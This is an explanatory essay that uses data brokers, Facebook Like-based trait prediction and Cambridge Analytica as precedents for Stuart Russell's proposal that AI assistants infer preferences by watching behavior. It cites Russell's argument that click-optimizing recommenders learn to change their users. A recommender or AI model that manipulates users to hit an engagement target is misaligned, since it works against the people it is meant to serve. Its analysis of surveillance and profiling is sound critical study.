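# Behavioral Advertising and Engagement-Based Recommenders as Precedents for Assistants That Learn Preferences by Watching People

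## Why an assistant would learn values from behavior

Behavioral advertising means choosing which ad to show a person based on records of what they have done, online or off. A recommender selects and orders items such as videos, posts or products for each user. Many of the largest rank items by predicted engagement, which is measured use of the service, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. Companies have run both kinds of system for more than two decades. Both depend on preference inference, which means estimating what a person wants from evidence about them, and most of that evidence comes from tracking what people do.

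An AI assistant, a system that answers, advises or acts for a particular user, also has to work out what that user wants. Some researchers in AI alignment, which tries to get AI systems to do what people actually want, have proposed that assistants should learn this from behavior too. The best known is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook. Advertising and recommendation are the closest thing to a large trial of this idea, although nobody designed them as one.

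### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) criticizes the usual way of building AI, in which engineers write down an objective for the machine to pursue. This works for chess but works badly in ordinary life, because nobody can write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever the designers left out. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that ordinary people would say they want a self-driving car to avoid collisions. But a car that puts safety above everything else drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick.

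Russell's alternative has three principles, which he offers as a guide for researchers and not as rules to program in:

1. The machine has one aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as it can.
2. It starts out not knowing what those preferences are.
3. Whatever it learns about them comes, in the end, from human behavior.

The second principle provides most of the safety, because a person shouting "stop" gives a machine useful information only if the machine is uncertain of its objective. The third principle leads to watching people.

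Russell uses the word "preferences" very broadly. Suppose you could watch two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead from now on, and say which life you would rather have, or that you don't mind. Your preferences are everything such comparisons would reveal, so they cover pizza toppings as well as the fate of your grandchildren. Russell avoids the word "values" because it sounds like a moral code that somebody has to pick and install. He wants a separate predictive model for each person on Earth. As evidence that this is feasible, he points out that Facebook already maintained more than two billion individual profiles.

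Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines "behavior" broadly, counting choices, commands, requests, permissions, inaction, artifacts and social structures. The book adds films, novels and Sumerian records of copper traded for barley. Even an empty house is evidence of what people want, because they keep vases in the middle of the table to stop them from falling off and breaking.

Russell counts so much behavior as evidence of preferences partly because of how he connects preferences to choices. He argues that if a preference made no difference to any choice a person makes or might make, it would probably be meaningless to say the preference exists. On this view, everything people care about must affect some choice they make or might make, and any choice might reveal some of it. But a machine that watches people sees only the choices they actually face.

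Learning from behavior is also different from copying it. Russell's example is an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's university. A machine that watches him should conclude that he badly wants his children to be educated, and then look for ways to help that don't hurt other people.

### Revealed and stated preference

The idea of inferring what people want from their choices comes from economics. Economists had long explained purchases by "utility", a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could measure. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B. The theory requires only consistency, meaning that the same shopper should not buy B on another day when A is affordable. A revealed preference is what a person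 is taken to want based on what they choose or do, while a stated preference is what they say they want when asked.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern again connected consistent choice with utility. Russell explains their theorem in Carroll's podcast interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, pineapple to sausage, and plain to pineapple would pay for each swap and end up with the pizza they started with. If a person's preferences are free of circles like this and a few other inconsistencies, you can describe their choices as if they were maximizing a utility function. They don't have to calculate anything to choose this way, just as a person doesn't calculate before blinking to protect their eye from a finger.

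Russell keeps the utility function but treats a person's choices as only evidence of their preferences, because people are imperfect and don't always choose what they prefer. Utility functions are often paired with a strict reading of revealed preference, on which a person who watches a video prefers watching it by definition. For Russell, what people say is also evidence. It is more direct than a click, but people may be dishonest or mistaken about themselves.

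### Inverse reinforcement learning and the assistance game

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a programmer supplies a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) and the system learns behavior that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, with the system observing behavior and computing which reward function would best explain it. Russell proposed the method in 1998 and developed it with the computer scientist Andrew Ng. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of Russell's book, gives the example of an assistant that observes whether its owner prefers window or aisle seats on a plane and adjusts accordingly.

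The original method treats the person as something to observe from outside. But people who know that a machine is learning from them can help it learn. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues formalized this in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with a model researchers now call an assistance game. One reward function scores both the person and the machine, but only the person knows what it is. The machine begins with a probability for each candidate function and updates those probabilities as they both act. The person may demonstrate, correct the machine, or say what they want, and the machine can treat each action as possible teaching.

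Uncertainty about what a person wants gives a machine a reason to ask before acting. In an example that Quanta Magazine describes, a robot named Robbie can book an expensive hotel room for a woman named Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, and doing nothing is worth 0. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking has an expected payoff of +10. Asking first raises it to +18, because Harriet will veto the booking whenever she would dislike the room. Russell and his collaborators proved that, in general, such a machine does better by leaving the decision to the person, unless it is already certain what she would decide. The simple version assumes that Harriet decides in line with her own preferences.

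According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work on these games mostly used small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons and around ten or fewer possible settings of the reward. *AssistanceZero* itself used an environment with roughly 10^400 possible settings. Real preferences are more complicated than that, but the mathematics can now be applied beyond toy problems.

### The noisy-choice formula

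A system that infers preferences from actions needs a user model, which is an assumption about how preferences produce behavior. Assuming that people always choose what is best for them soon leads to wrong inferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might well infer that the player wanted to lose.

The standard repair is to assume that people usually choose what is better for them, and make mistakes more often when the stakes are small:

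P(action | preferences) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The left side is the probability that a person with given preferences takes a given action. "Utility" is how much the result of that action is worth to that person. The function exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, so a better option gets a larger share of the probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing the right side for each available action by the total over all of them makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta) sets how closely choices follow utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best option. AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a formula of the same shape in physics, and economists call it the logit model.

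For example, a user might either value a video at +1 or dislike it at −1, with leaving worth 0 and β = 1. If the value is +1, the chance of watching is e ÷ (e + 1), or 0.73. If it is −1, the chance is 0.27. The system starts by giving each value a 50% probability. Each watch multiplies the odds of +1 by 0.73 ÷ 0.27, or about 2.7. After three watches, the odds are about 20 to 1, so the system assigns a 95% probability to the user valuing the video.

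Now suppose the user watches out of habit. For example, the next video starts by itself, and the user stays 90% of the time whether they value it or not. Each watch is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so three watches give no evidence about whether the user values the video. A system using the first user model would still report 95%. It would often do so for people who dislike the video, since they would sit through three in a row 73% of the time.

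A more careful system could start by assigning equal probability to choice and habit. The table shows each system's updated probability that the user values the video.

| Watches in a row | Assumes choice | Assumes habit | Even odds on choice or habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 53% |

The last column rises and then falls back, because a long unbroken run looks more and more like habit. So more of the same data does not make inferences from a doubtful user model reliable. Data of another kind would help, such as whether the user ever searches for the video, what they do when autoplay is off, or what they say about the video the next day.

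### Why the method favors broad observation

This is one reason why learning from behavior tends to lead to watching more of a person's life. Another is that an assistant meant to serve everything a person cares about can't learn it all from their viewing history. The assistant also needs context, because people act within layers of plans. A keystroke makes sense only as part of a word, an essay and perhaps a career.

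In conference slides, Russell (2017) pointed to "vast amounts of evidence" about human behavior, and Russell's book gives the abundance of such data as a reason for optimism. It mentions direct observation "via camera, keyboard, and touch screen" by billions of machines that share data with one another, subject to privacy constraints. Russell also describes the MavHome, an experimental smart home from 2003, where residents often had to sit in the dark when visitors stayed past the usual bedtime. Russell blames failures of this kind on poor sensing and on the system's inability to understand what was going on in the house.

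Russell envisions a personal assistant with access to the user's email, text messages and phone calls, and to conversations at home through a smart speaker. This would give it a reasonably complete picture of the user's life, perhaps fuller than the one a nineteenth-century butler had of an aristocratic family. He expects this to raise privacy concerns, and he concedes that an assistant is probably not much use if it knows nothing about the user or can't pool information from many users.

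He still denies that people must give up their privacy to benefit. Secure multiparty computation, a set of cryptographic techniques, lets an algorithm learn from many people's encrypted data, so users can pool what they know without exposing it. He writes that it "remains to be seen" whether companies will adopt such methods without a push from legislators. He is more certain that users will trust an assistant only if its first duty is to them and not to the corporation that made it.

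The cryptography addresses only part of the worry. It can hide each person's records while a system learns from everyone's, but the assistant in the house must still know its own user in detail. Encryption during learning also does not by itself limit what a company does with the conclusions. That depends on who controls the system and what they want from it, which are matters of business and law.

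Companies that sell ads or rank feeds have faced that question for years with the same sort of data. The large difference from Russell's design is that most of their systems aim at a fixed target such as clicks. Russell argues in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that systems of this kind learn to change their users. Like Russell's design, they infer what people are like or what they want from watching them. The questions worth asking about each system are what the company observed, what it inferred, how often the inference was right, who used it and for what purpose, and how people reacted when they found out.

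## Data brokers: profiles built from web tracking

A data broker is a company that collects records about people it has no dealings with and sells profiles of them. Many brokers look at the sites a person visits, infer a label such as "man between 25 and 54" or "interested in travel", and sell it to advertisers. Some labels describe what a person wants, while others describe traits such as age and sex, which advertisers use as a rough guide to what the person might buy. Researchers have compared a fair number of these labels with what people report about themselves, and many were wrong.

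### One page visit

Suppose a woman opens an article about walking holidays on a newspaper's website. The page contains code from other companies, so her browser contacts them as well as the newspaper. Each of them can store a cookie, a small file that usually holds an ID, in her browser. The newspaper's cookie is called a first-party cookie, and the other companies' are called third-party cookies. Third-party cookies are better for tracking because the same company may have code on thousands of sites. Whenever the woman opens one of those sites, her browser sends the company its cookie, and the company adds the visit to its record for that ID.

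Web trackers are hard to avoid. Half of the users in *Exposed* (2025) encountered an ad tracker or a third-party cookie within 12 hours of the start of measurement, and the average visit involved about six third-party cookies. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) found that third parties set long-lived cookies on over 40% of sites even after the visitor refused them.

Only the domain that set a cookie can read it, so two trackers can both have records of the woman without knowing that she is the same person. Companies get around this with cookie matching, also called cookie syncing. In an example from *Cookie Synchronization* (2018), one company knows a user as user123 and another knows the same user as userABC. The user visits a page that carries code from the first company only. That code makthe browser request an address at the second company that contains "user123".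 The browser attaches the second company's own cookie, as with any request, so the second company receives both IDs and learns which page the user is on. The two companies can then merge their records from server to server. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) reports that 53 firms see more than 91% of users' browsing, counting only the syncing that researchers can observe.

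While the page loads, the newspaper auctions the empty ad slot. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, described this process in its *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019). The newspaper's software sends a "bid request" to an exchange, which passes it to buying platforms that act for advertisers. The request usually includes cookie IDs, an IP address, a location and the device type, and it may list audience segments the visitor belongs to. The standard codes for page content include categories such as mental health and infectious diseases. A platform that recognizes the ID can look up the labels attached to it and decide how much to bid. The highest bidder's ad appears, and the auction takes about a tenth of a second.

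Losing bidders also receive the data. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, warned in 2024 that few if any technical controls stop them from keeping it. It alleged that the data broker Mobilewalla had kept information from auctions it lost, although the exchanges prohibited any use except advertising. This is an example of secondary use, in which data is used for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Location data like Mobilewalla's can reveal visits to clinics, churches and union offices. The remedies in the case banned Mobilewalla from collecting or keeping auction data for any purpose except taking part in auctions.

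### From browsing record to label

The broker then turns the long list of pages attached to an ID into labels that advertisers will buy. Visits to makeup sites might produce the label "female", and visits to retirement sites an older age bracket. Brokers keep their actual rules and models secret. Jordan Abbott, chief privacy officer of Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, called its inferences "informed guesses" in The Record's *'Junk inferences' by data brokers are a problem for consumers*.

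A broker generally records only the presence of a trait. It sells a list of people "interested in sports" but has no list of people who aren't, so a missing label can mean either that the person dislikes sports or that the broker doesn't know. Brokers also earn more from a person who appears on more lists. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy chief at a large advertising company, told The Record that she had seen the same person labeled both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. When she requested her own data, she found that a large broker had listed her as a Southeast Asian single mother of two, though she is married and has no children or Asian ancestry.

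Researchers who requested their own files under California's privacy law found similar problems. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) reports that four brokers sent vague inferences, such as several age ranges for one person or interests that contradicted each other. Two brokers wrongly inferred that a researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish. These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to repeat the funny ones. Measuring the error rate requires a large group of people whose real traits are known.

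### Three field tests

The best-known measurement study, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), tested more than 90 audience segments from 19 brokers.

The first test covered the whole process, from choosing the data to delivering the ads. In early 2016, the researchers asked six buying platforms to show a charity campaign to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. Each platform chose its own data and websites. The audience-measurement company Nielsen then checked who had seen the ads, using its own panel and data from Facebook. On average, 59% of the impressions (single showings of an ad) reached men in the target group, with individual platforms ranging from 40% to 72%. Men of that age made up about 26.5% of Australian internet users, so the platforms' average was a little more than twice what showing the ads at random would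 have achieved.

This could reflect good data or a good choice of websites, so the second test looked at brokers' labels alone. The researchers matched brokers' cookies with those of a survey panel whose members had reported their age and gender. Of the people the brokers labeled as men aged 25 to 54, only 24.4% were, slightly below the 26.5% expected by chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the brokers, because for most of them the researchers could check only men aged 25 to 44. But labels for gender alone did no better than chance either. Across 14 brokers, the label "male" was right 42.3% of the time on average, ranging from 25.7% to 62.7%.

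The brokers' "male" labels may have been wrong more than half the time because the panel contained more women than men. The 50% benchmark is the share of men among internet users in general, and even random labels would fall below it on such a panel. The gender result is therefore weak evidence that brokers do worse than chance, but it gives no sign that most of them do much better. They did somewhat better on age, perhaps because browsing reveals more about age than about gender.

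The third test used the same panel to check interests, and the hit rates look high: 87.4% for sports, 82.1% for fitness and 72.8% for travel.

### Why a high hit rate can carry little information

A broker could label everyone in a country "interested in sports" without looking at any data. If 67% of people there are interested in sports, 67% of the labels will be correct. A hit rate therefore means little until it is compared with the base rate, the share of people who have the trait.

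The comparison is easier in odds. In the previous section, each watch multiplied the odds that the user valued the video by about 2.7. The last column of the table gives the same sort of multiplier for each label, calculated from the averages that Neumann and colleagues report. A multiplier of 1 means the label provides no information.

| Label | Hit rate | Base rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
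| Man aged 25–54, with buying platform | 59% | 26.5% | 4.0 |
| Man aged 25–54, broker alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.9 |
| Male | 42.3% | 50% | 0.7 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.6 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 2.1 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 3.4 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 5.0 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 2.1 |

The travel label is right more than twice as often as the label for ages 35 to 44, yet the two carry about the same amount of information. The interest labels still look like the better product, but their base rates are uncertain. The researchers counted people as interested in travel if they wanted to travel at least once, for work or pleasure, or wanted to read about it. They used the share of Australians with a passport as the base rate. They acknowledge that the true figure may be higher, and with a definition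 this broad, it could be much higher. If 73% of the panel met the definition, the travel label would carry no information.

The definition also shows that such a label has little to do with preferences in Russell's sense. It indicates that someone would like to travel at least once, but not where, with whom, or what they would give up for it.

### Whose behavior is it?

The noisy-choice formula in the previous section assumes that one person made all the choices. But a cookie belongs to a browser, and a family may share one computer. If a father reads football news and his daughter looks up makeup, the broker records both interests under one ID and can't tell the two people apart.

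Neumann and colleagues found that the label "male" was right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% of the time in households with children, a gap they attribute to shared devices. But sharing can't fully explain the errors, because even 51.4% is hardly better than chance. Brokers also see only the sites that carry their partners' code, and they may fail to connect a person's phone with their laptop.

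Some companies specialize in connecting records. An advertiser with a list of customers can pay one of them to find those customers' devices. The company usually advertises its match rate, the share of the list for which it found a device. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) examined how often these matches identified the right person. They used data from 2019 and 2020, when a polling company they were both associated with had LiveRamp and Kochava link US voter records to phone IDs. The polling company could also survey the phones' users about their age and gender.

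Kochava linked each matched phone to almost eight voters on average. It labeled some of these links as matches to an individual and not just a household, but age bracket and gender both agreed with the survey in only 23.6% of those links. For LiveRamp, the figure was 21.8%, based on only 119 links. With five age brackets and two genders, random pairs would agree about 10% of the time.

Konitzer and Rothschild estimated the share of correct links with a simple model. Let π be that share, and suppose that correct links always agree on age and gender while wrong ones agree with probability b. The observed agreement a is then

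a = π + (1 − π) × b, which gives π = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b).

For Kochava's individual matches, a is 0.236 and b is 0.10, so π is about 0.15. For LiveRamp, π is about 0.13. Roughly one link in seven therefore led to the right person. If people misreport their age or gender in 10% of correct links, Kochava's π rises only to 0.17. The estimate depends more on b, which is uncertain because a wrong link often leads to somebody in the same household, and nobody knows exactly how often two members of a household share both an age bracket and a gender. The data are also old, and matching may have improved since then.

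Another experiment gives more reason to think that some matches were close to made up. Researchers took 100,000 real business contacts, removed the addresses and phone numbers, and added five digits to the name part of each email address, so almost none of the altered addresses should have belonged to anyone. Google and Facebook each matched under 1% of them. A commercial matching service reported matches for 74.0%, almost the same as the 75.2% it had reported for the real contacts.

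### First-party data and rarer audiences

Ads shown at random often reach sports fans, because there are so many of them. Tracking ought to be more valuable for reaching rare groups, because showing ads to everybody wastes nearly all the money. The same team that altered the email addresses tested this in the United States in 2019 and 2020 with a large IT company that wanted to reach people who help decide on IT purchases.

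Among randomly chosen visitors to a network of websites and apps, 16% had some responsibility for such purchases. Three brokers sold segments inferred from online signals, and only 9% to 11% of the people in them had that responsibility. For two other brokers, which sold lists of named people with job titles, the shares were 16% and 18%, statistically no better than random. When the researchers looked up a sample of the named people online, only about 17% of the job titles matched.

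First-party data, which a publisher collects from its own users, worked better. Of the visitors who said they regularly read about technology, 28% qualified, as did 42% of those who said they regularly read about business. The two groups had only 103 people in all, and their interests came from survey answers, not observed reading. Here, asking people worked better than guessing from their tracking data. Asking also avoided the matching problem, because the publisher could use one cookie to store the answer and recognize the visitor later.

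Broker profiles do not seem to have become much more accurate since. Nico Neumann told The Record that the profiles many brokers sold in 2024 were no better than those his team had measured eight years earlier. Location data is an important exception because it records where a phone has been, which leaves much less to guess. In the same article, the ad-fraud researcher Augustine Fou called it scarily accurate and pointed to its use in outing a Catholic priest.

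### Whom brokers profile badly

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), Neumann, Tucker and colleagues ran five further tests with 15 brokers and found that better-off people are more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. The choice of broker explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, which depended on the person, particularly how much time they spent online and how many devices they owned. People with lower incomes leave less data for brokers to work from.

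Brokers' predictions of race were also wrong or missing more often for people of color, particularly Hispanic and Asian people, according to a summary of a talk by Catherine Tucker in MSI's *Data Deserts and Algorithmic Exclusion* (2023). Tucker concluded that privacy is a rich person's concern, while poorer people have more to fear from inaccuracy.

The harm from an inaccurate profile depends on what buyers do with it. A wrong label used to target a shoe ad does the person no harm, and some people might prefer that their profiles be inaccurate. But insurers also buy personal data to help set prices, the data-broker researcher Justin Sherman told The Record, and a wrong guess there could raise someone's premium, probably without that person ever learning why.

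### What tracking is worth

An advertiser can tolerate many errors if the data is cheap enough. Neumann and colleagues collected typical prices for Australia and the United States and compared the extra cost of targeting with the extra accuracy. Targeting raised the price of a thousand ordinary banner ads from about $1.67 to $4.20, and the price of a thousand video ads from $11.98 to $18.90.

Dividing each price by the share of ads that reached the right people in the first test gives the cost of a thousand impressions on men aged 25 to 54:

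| | With targeting | Without targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Banner ads | $7.12 | $6.30 |
| Video ads | $32.03 | $45.21 |

Targeting made banner ads about 13% more expensive per man reached and video ads about 29% cheaper. Brokers charge a fixed fee of about $1.33 per thousand impressions, which nearly doubles the cost of a cheap banner slot but adds proportionally little to the cost of an expensive video slot. At these prices, a buying platform needs about 67% accuracy for banner targeting to pay off, and only two of the six reached it. The calculation treats an impression on the wrong person as worthless and leaves out purchases, so it measures the value of reaching a demographic group, not the value of a sale.

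In these figures, publishers gain nothing from the tracking. The website receives $1.36 per thousand banner ads whether or not they are targeted. That is 81% of what the advertiser pays for untargeted ads and 32% of what it pays for targeted ones. Almost all of the extra money goes to brokers and the companies that run the buying. But Neumann and colleagues assumed that targeting doesn't change the publisher's price, and in a real auction it might. The ICO reported that the industry finds detailed bid requests more attractive, either because they bring in more revenue or because they are meant to allow better targeting. The FTC noted that buyers have pushed publishers to share as much data as possible in return for valuing their ad space more highly.

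Higher bids would show that buyers value the data, but not that it is accurate, because an advertiser usually can't check who saw an ad. Tracking can also cost a publisher money. Once an advertiser can recognize a newspaper's readers elsewhere, it can wait and show them ads on a cheaper site.

The industry argues that ads pay for services people use for free, and that targeting makes the ads worth more. The ICO accepted a good deal of this, acknowledging that advertising funds much of what people enjoy online and that automated auctions can bring publishers more potential buyers and help them sell slots that would otherwise stay empty. It also cited the financial weakness of many smaller UK publishers as a reason to move carefully.

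A similar argument applies to small sellers. A large retailer has years of customer records and can afford to advertise to everyone. A new company selling climbing shoes has no such records and a smaller budget, so buying a list of likely climbers may be its only affordable way to reach strangers. This is a good argument for targeting that works, but a weaker one for brokers' segments, because a small company has less money to waste on bad labels and less ability to test them. The shoe company might do better to advertise on climbing websites, which requires no record of anyone's browsing elsewhere.

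Advertisers that give up on third-party data but still want detailed targeting will turn to companies with many logged-in users, such as Meta and Google. The Record reported that these two already have more accurate data than the brokers. Taking business away from brokers may simply send it to them.

Public support for funding free content with ads depends heavily on how much people know about the practice. In a survey of 2,300 people for the ICO, 63% found it acceptable at first, and 36% did after the interviewers explained how real-time bidding works.

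## Facebook Likes and Cambridge Analytica

Data brokers' labels for gender did no better than chance, but researchers using Facebook Likes did far better. A Like is a click that marks a user's approval of a page, photo, product or post, and in 2013 Likes were public by default. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used them to predict gender, religion, politics, drug use and sexual orientation. The researchers had two advantages over a broker: thousands of people's real traits to learn from, and accounts that usually belong to one person, whereas a whole family may share a browser.

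### From Likes to traits

The data came from 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered personality tests. The researchers took the volunteers' traits from their profiles, test scores and survey answers, and judged ethnicity from profile pictures.

They built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell held a 1 if the volunteer had that Like and a 0 otherwise, and only about 0.3% of cells held a 1. A table this large and empty is hard to learn from, so they compressed it with singular-value decomposition, which finds columns that tend to go together. If most people who like one country singer also like three others, a single number can stand for a taste in country music. This left 100 numbers, or components, for each person (30 for a few traits known for fewer people).

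To predict age, they fitted a linear regression:

age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

Each C is one of the person's components, and fitting the model sets α and the βs to the values that bring the predictions closest to people's real ages. For yes-or-no traits, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. The researchers fitted each model on nine tenths of the volunteers and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

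| Groups to tell apart | AUC (chance = 0.50) |
|---|---|
| African American and white people | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Gay and straight women | 0.75 |
| People whose parents did or did not separate before they were 21 | 0.60 |

For traits measured on a scale, accuracy is instead the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. The correlation was 0.75 for age, 0.43 for openness to new experiences, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

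Many of the most informative Likes look harmless. Liking curly fries or thunderstorms predicted high intelligence, for no obvious reason. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay, so the model relied on weaker evidence, such as Likes for Britney Spears or *Desperate Housewives*. A single Like of this kind reveals little about a person, but the model could combine the evidence from a hundred of them.

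A man who avoids gay pages may therefore still reveal that he is gay. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because the researchers knew men's orientation only from the sex they said they were interested in on their profiles. Men who hide their orientation were either missing from the test or mislabeled as straight, and they may also be more careful about what they Like.

### What an AUC of 0.88 means

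An AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88 means there is an 88% chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. It does not mean that the model labels 88% of men correctly. The comparison always includes exactly one gay man, which is information that somebody looking at a single stranger's profile doesn't have.

Only 4.3% of the men in the sample were gay, so the base rate matters here, as it did with the brokers' labels. Assume that the scores of gay and straight men form two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.88 then means that one cutoff labels about 80% of each group correctly. The table applies this cutoff and a stricter one to 10,000 men to show what the model adds.

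| Cutoff | Gay men flagged (of 430) | Straight men flagged (of 9,570) | Share of flagged men who are gay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right for 80% of each group | 344 | 1,914 | 15% |
| Flags only 1% of straight men | 109 | 96 | 53% |

With the looser cutoff, a flagged man is probably straight, although his odds of being gay are four times what they were before he was flagged. About half the men flagged by the stricter cutoff are gay, but it misses three quarters of the gay men.

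Errors like these would not reassure a man living where being gay is dangerous. Kosinski and colleagues warn that such predictions, correct or not, could threaten a person's freedom or even their life.

### Computers against friends

Two of the three researchers then helped compare computers' personality judgments with those of people who knew the person. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. Predictions from Likes had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, against 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the computer needed 10 Likes to beat a coworker and 70 to beat a close friend. Stanford News (2015) reported that only a spouse came close to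 the computer's full accuracy.

The comparison favors the computer in one way, because it measures accuracy by agreement with what people say about themselves. The model was trained on thousands of such answers, while the friends had only their own impressions. A friend who thinks you are less agreeable than you claim may be right. But the computer's judgments also predicted substance use, political attitudes and other outcomes better than the friends' judgments did, and sometimes better than the person's own questionnaire, so the model had learned more than how people like to describe themselves.

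Predictions can be more accurate than a friend's and still give a limited picture of someone. A correlation of 0.56 means that the predictions account for 31% of the variation, which is the correlation squared. The figures in other research are mostly lower. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits, or 8% to 16% of the variation.

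### Ads matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used real Facebook ads to test whether knowing someone's personality helps to sell things. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by Likes but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to find Likes typical of each personality type, such as "Stargate" for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts.

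In the first experiment, women in both groups saw ads for a British beauty retailer, written to appeal either to introverts or to extraverts. The second used the same design to test ads for a crossword app, with openness as the trait. The third advertised a puzzle game to people who already liked similar games and tended to be introverted. It compared the company's usual ad, which promised "intense action", with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day.

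| Product | Comparison | People reached | Purchases or installs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | Matching and mismatching ads | 3,129,993 | 390 | 1.54 |
| Crossword app | Matching and mismatching ads | 84,176 | 500 | 1.31 |
| Puzzle game | Tailored and usual ads | 534,250 | 1,837 | 1.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.54 means that the odds of a purchase were 54% higher with a matching ad. Purchases were rare, however. Matching ads produced about 15 purchases per 100,000 people and mismatching ads about 10, so matching gained one extra purchase for roughly every 19,000 people reached. Matching made no difference to clicks in that experiment. In the crossword experiment, the gain came from people low in openness, and matching had no clear effect on the others.

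The first two experiments also compare ads matched to a person's personality with mismatched ones. An advertiser who knows nothing about personality would run a general ad, which might do better than a mismatched one, so these experiments may overstate the benefit of targeting. Only the puzzle game experiment compared a matched ad with a general one, and its effect was the smallest. However, Matz and colleagues argue that their figures are conservative because they guessed each person's personality from a single Like.

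A more serious objection is that some of the measured effect may come from differences between the people who saw each ad. Ad platforms use software to show each ad to the people it expects to respond, rather than assigning ads at random, so two ads aimed at the same audience can reach different kinds of people. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes research that demonstrated this in a real test and concluded that such comparisons don't support causal claims the way randomized experiments do. The crossword figures suggest that assignment wasn't random there either. Among people low in openness, the matching ad reached 18,210 and the mismatching ad 8,926, whereas a random split would normally produce groups of similar size.

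### How the quiz app reached people's friends

Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm run by Alexander Nix, belonged to the British SCL group. Phillips's *Opinion of the Commission* sets out the FTC's findings on how the firm got its data. The firm had gone bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the FTC accepted the allegations as fact.

In late 2013 or early 2014, the firm learned of the Cambridge research on Likes and contacted academics there about a commercial version. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, agreed to work with it. Kogan already had a research app on Facebook, which made him especially useful. At the time, an app could collect data about its users and also about their friends, who had never seen the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access but gave existing apps another year.

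Kogan set up a company, signed a contract with SCL in June 2014 and turned the research app into a personality quiz. That summer a survey company recruited Americans to take it for a few dollars each. About half at first refused to share their Facebook data. The app then began to display a promise that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information". The promise was false because the app collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads straight to their profile.

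Kogan's method closely resembled that of the 2013 study. He trained a model on the quiz-takers' answers and Likes, then used it to score their friends from Likes alone. About 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, or around 200 per participant. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected worldwide, according to the ICO's (2020) letter to Parliament, which reported the conclusions of its three-year investigation of Cambridge Analytica.

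### From personality scores to campaigns

Kogan's company matched the scores to the records of about 30 million registered US voters by name, date of birth and location. SCL added the scores to a database that already held voter files and consumer data from brokers such as Acxiom. Its analysts then estimated each voter's party loyalty and other traits, and grouped similar voters as possible targets for political ads.

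The ICO suspected that some campaigns used this data, including in the 2016 US presidential election, but it could not establish which data went into which part of any campaign. It found that the data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because it covered American voters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* still states that the firm was involved in Vote Leave, one of the Brexit campaigns, but the ICO found only limited work on the membership data of UKIP, an anti-EU party.

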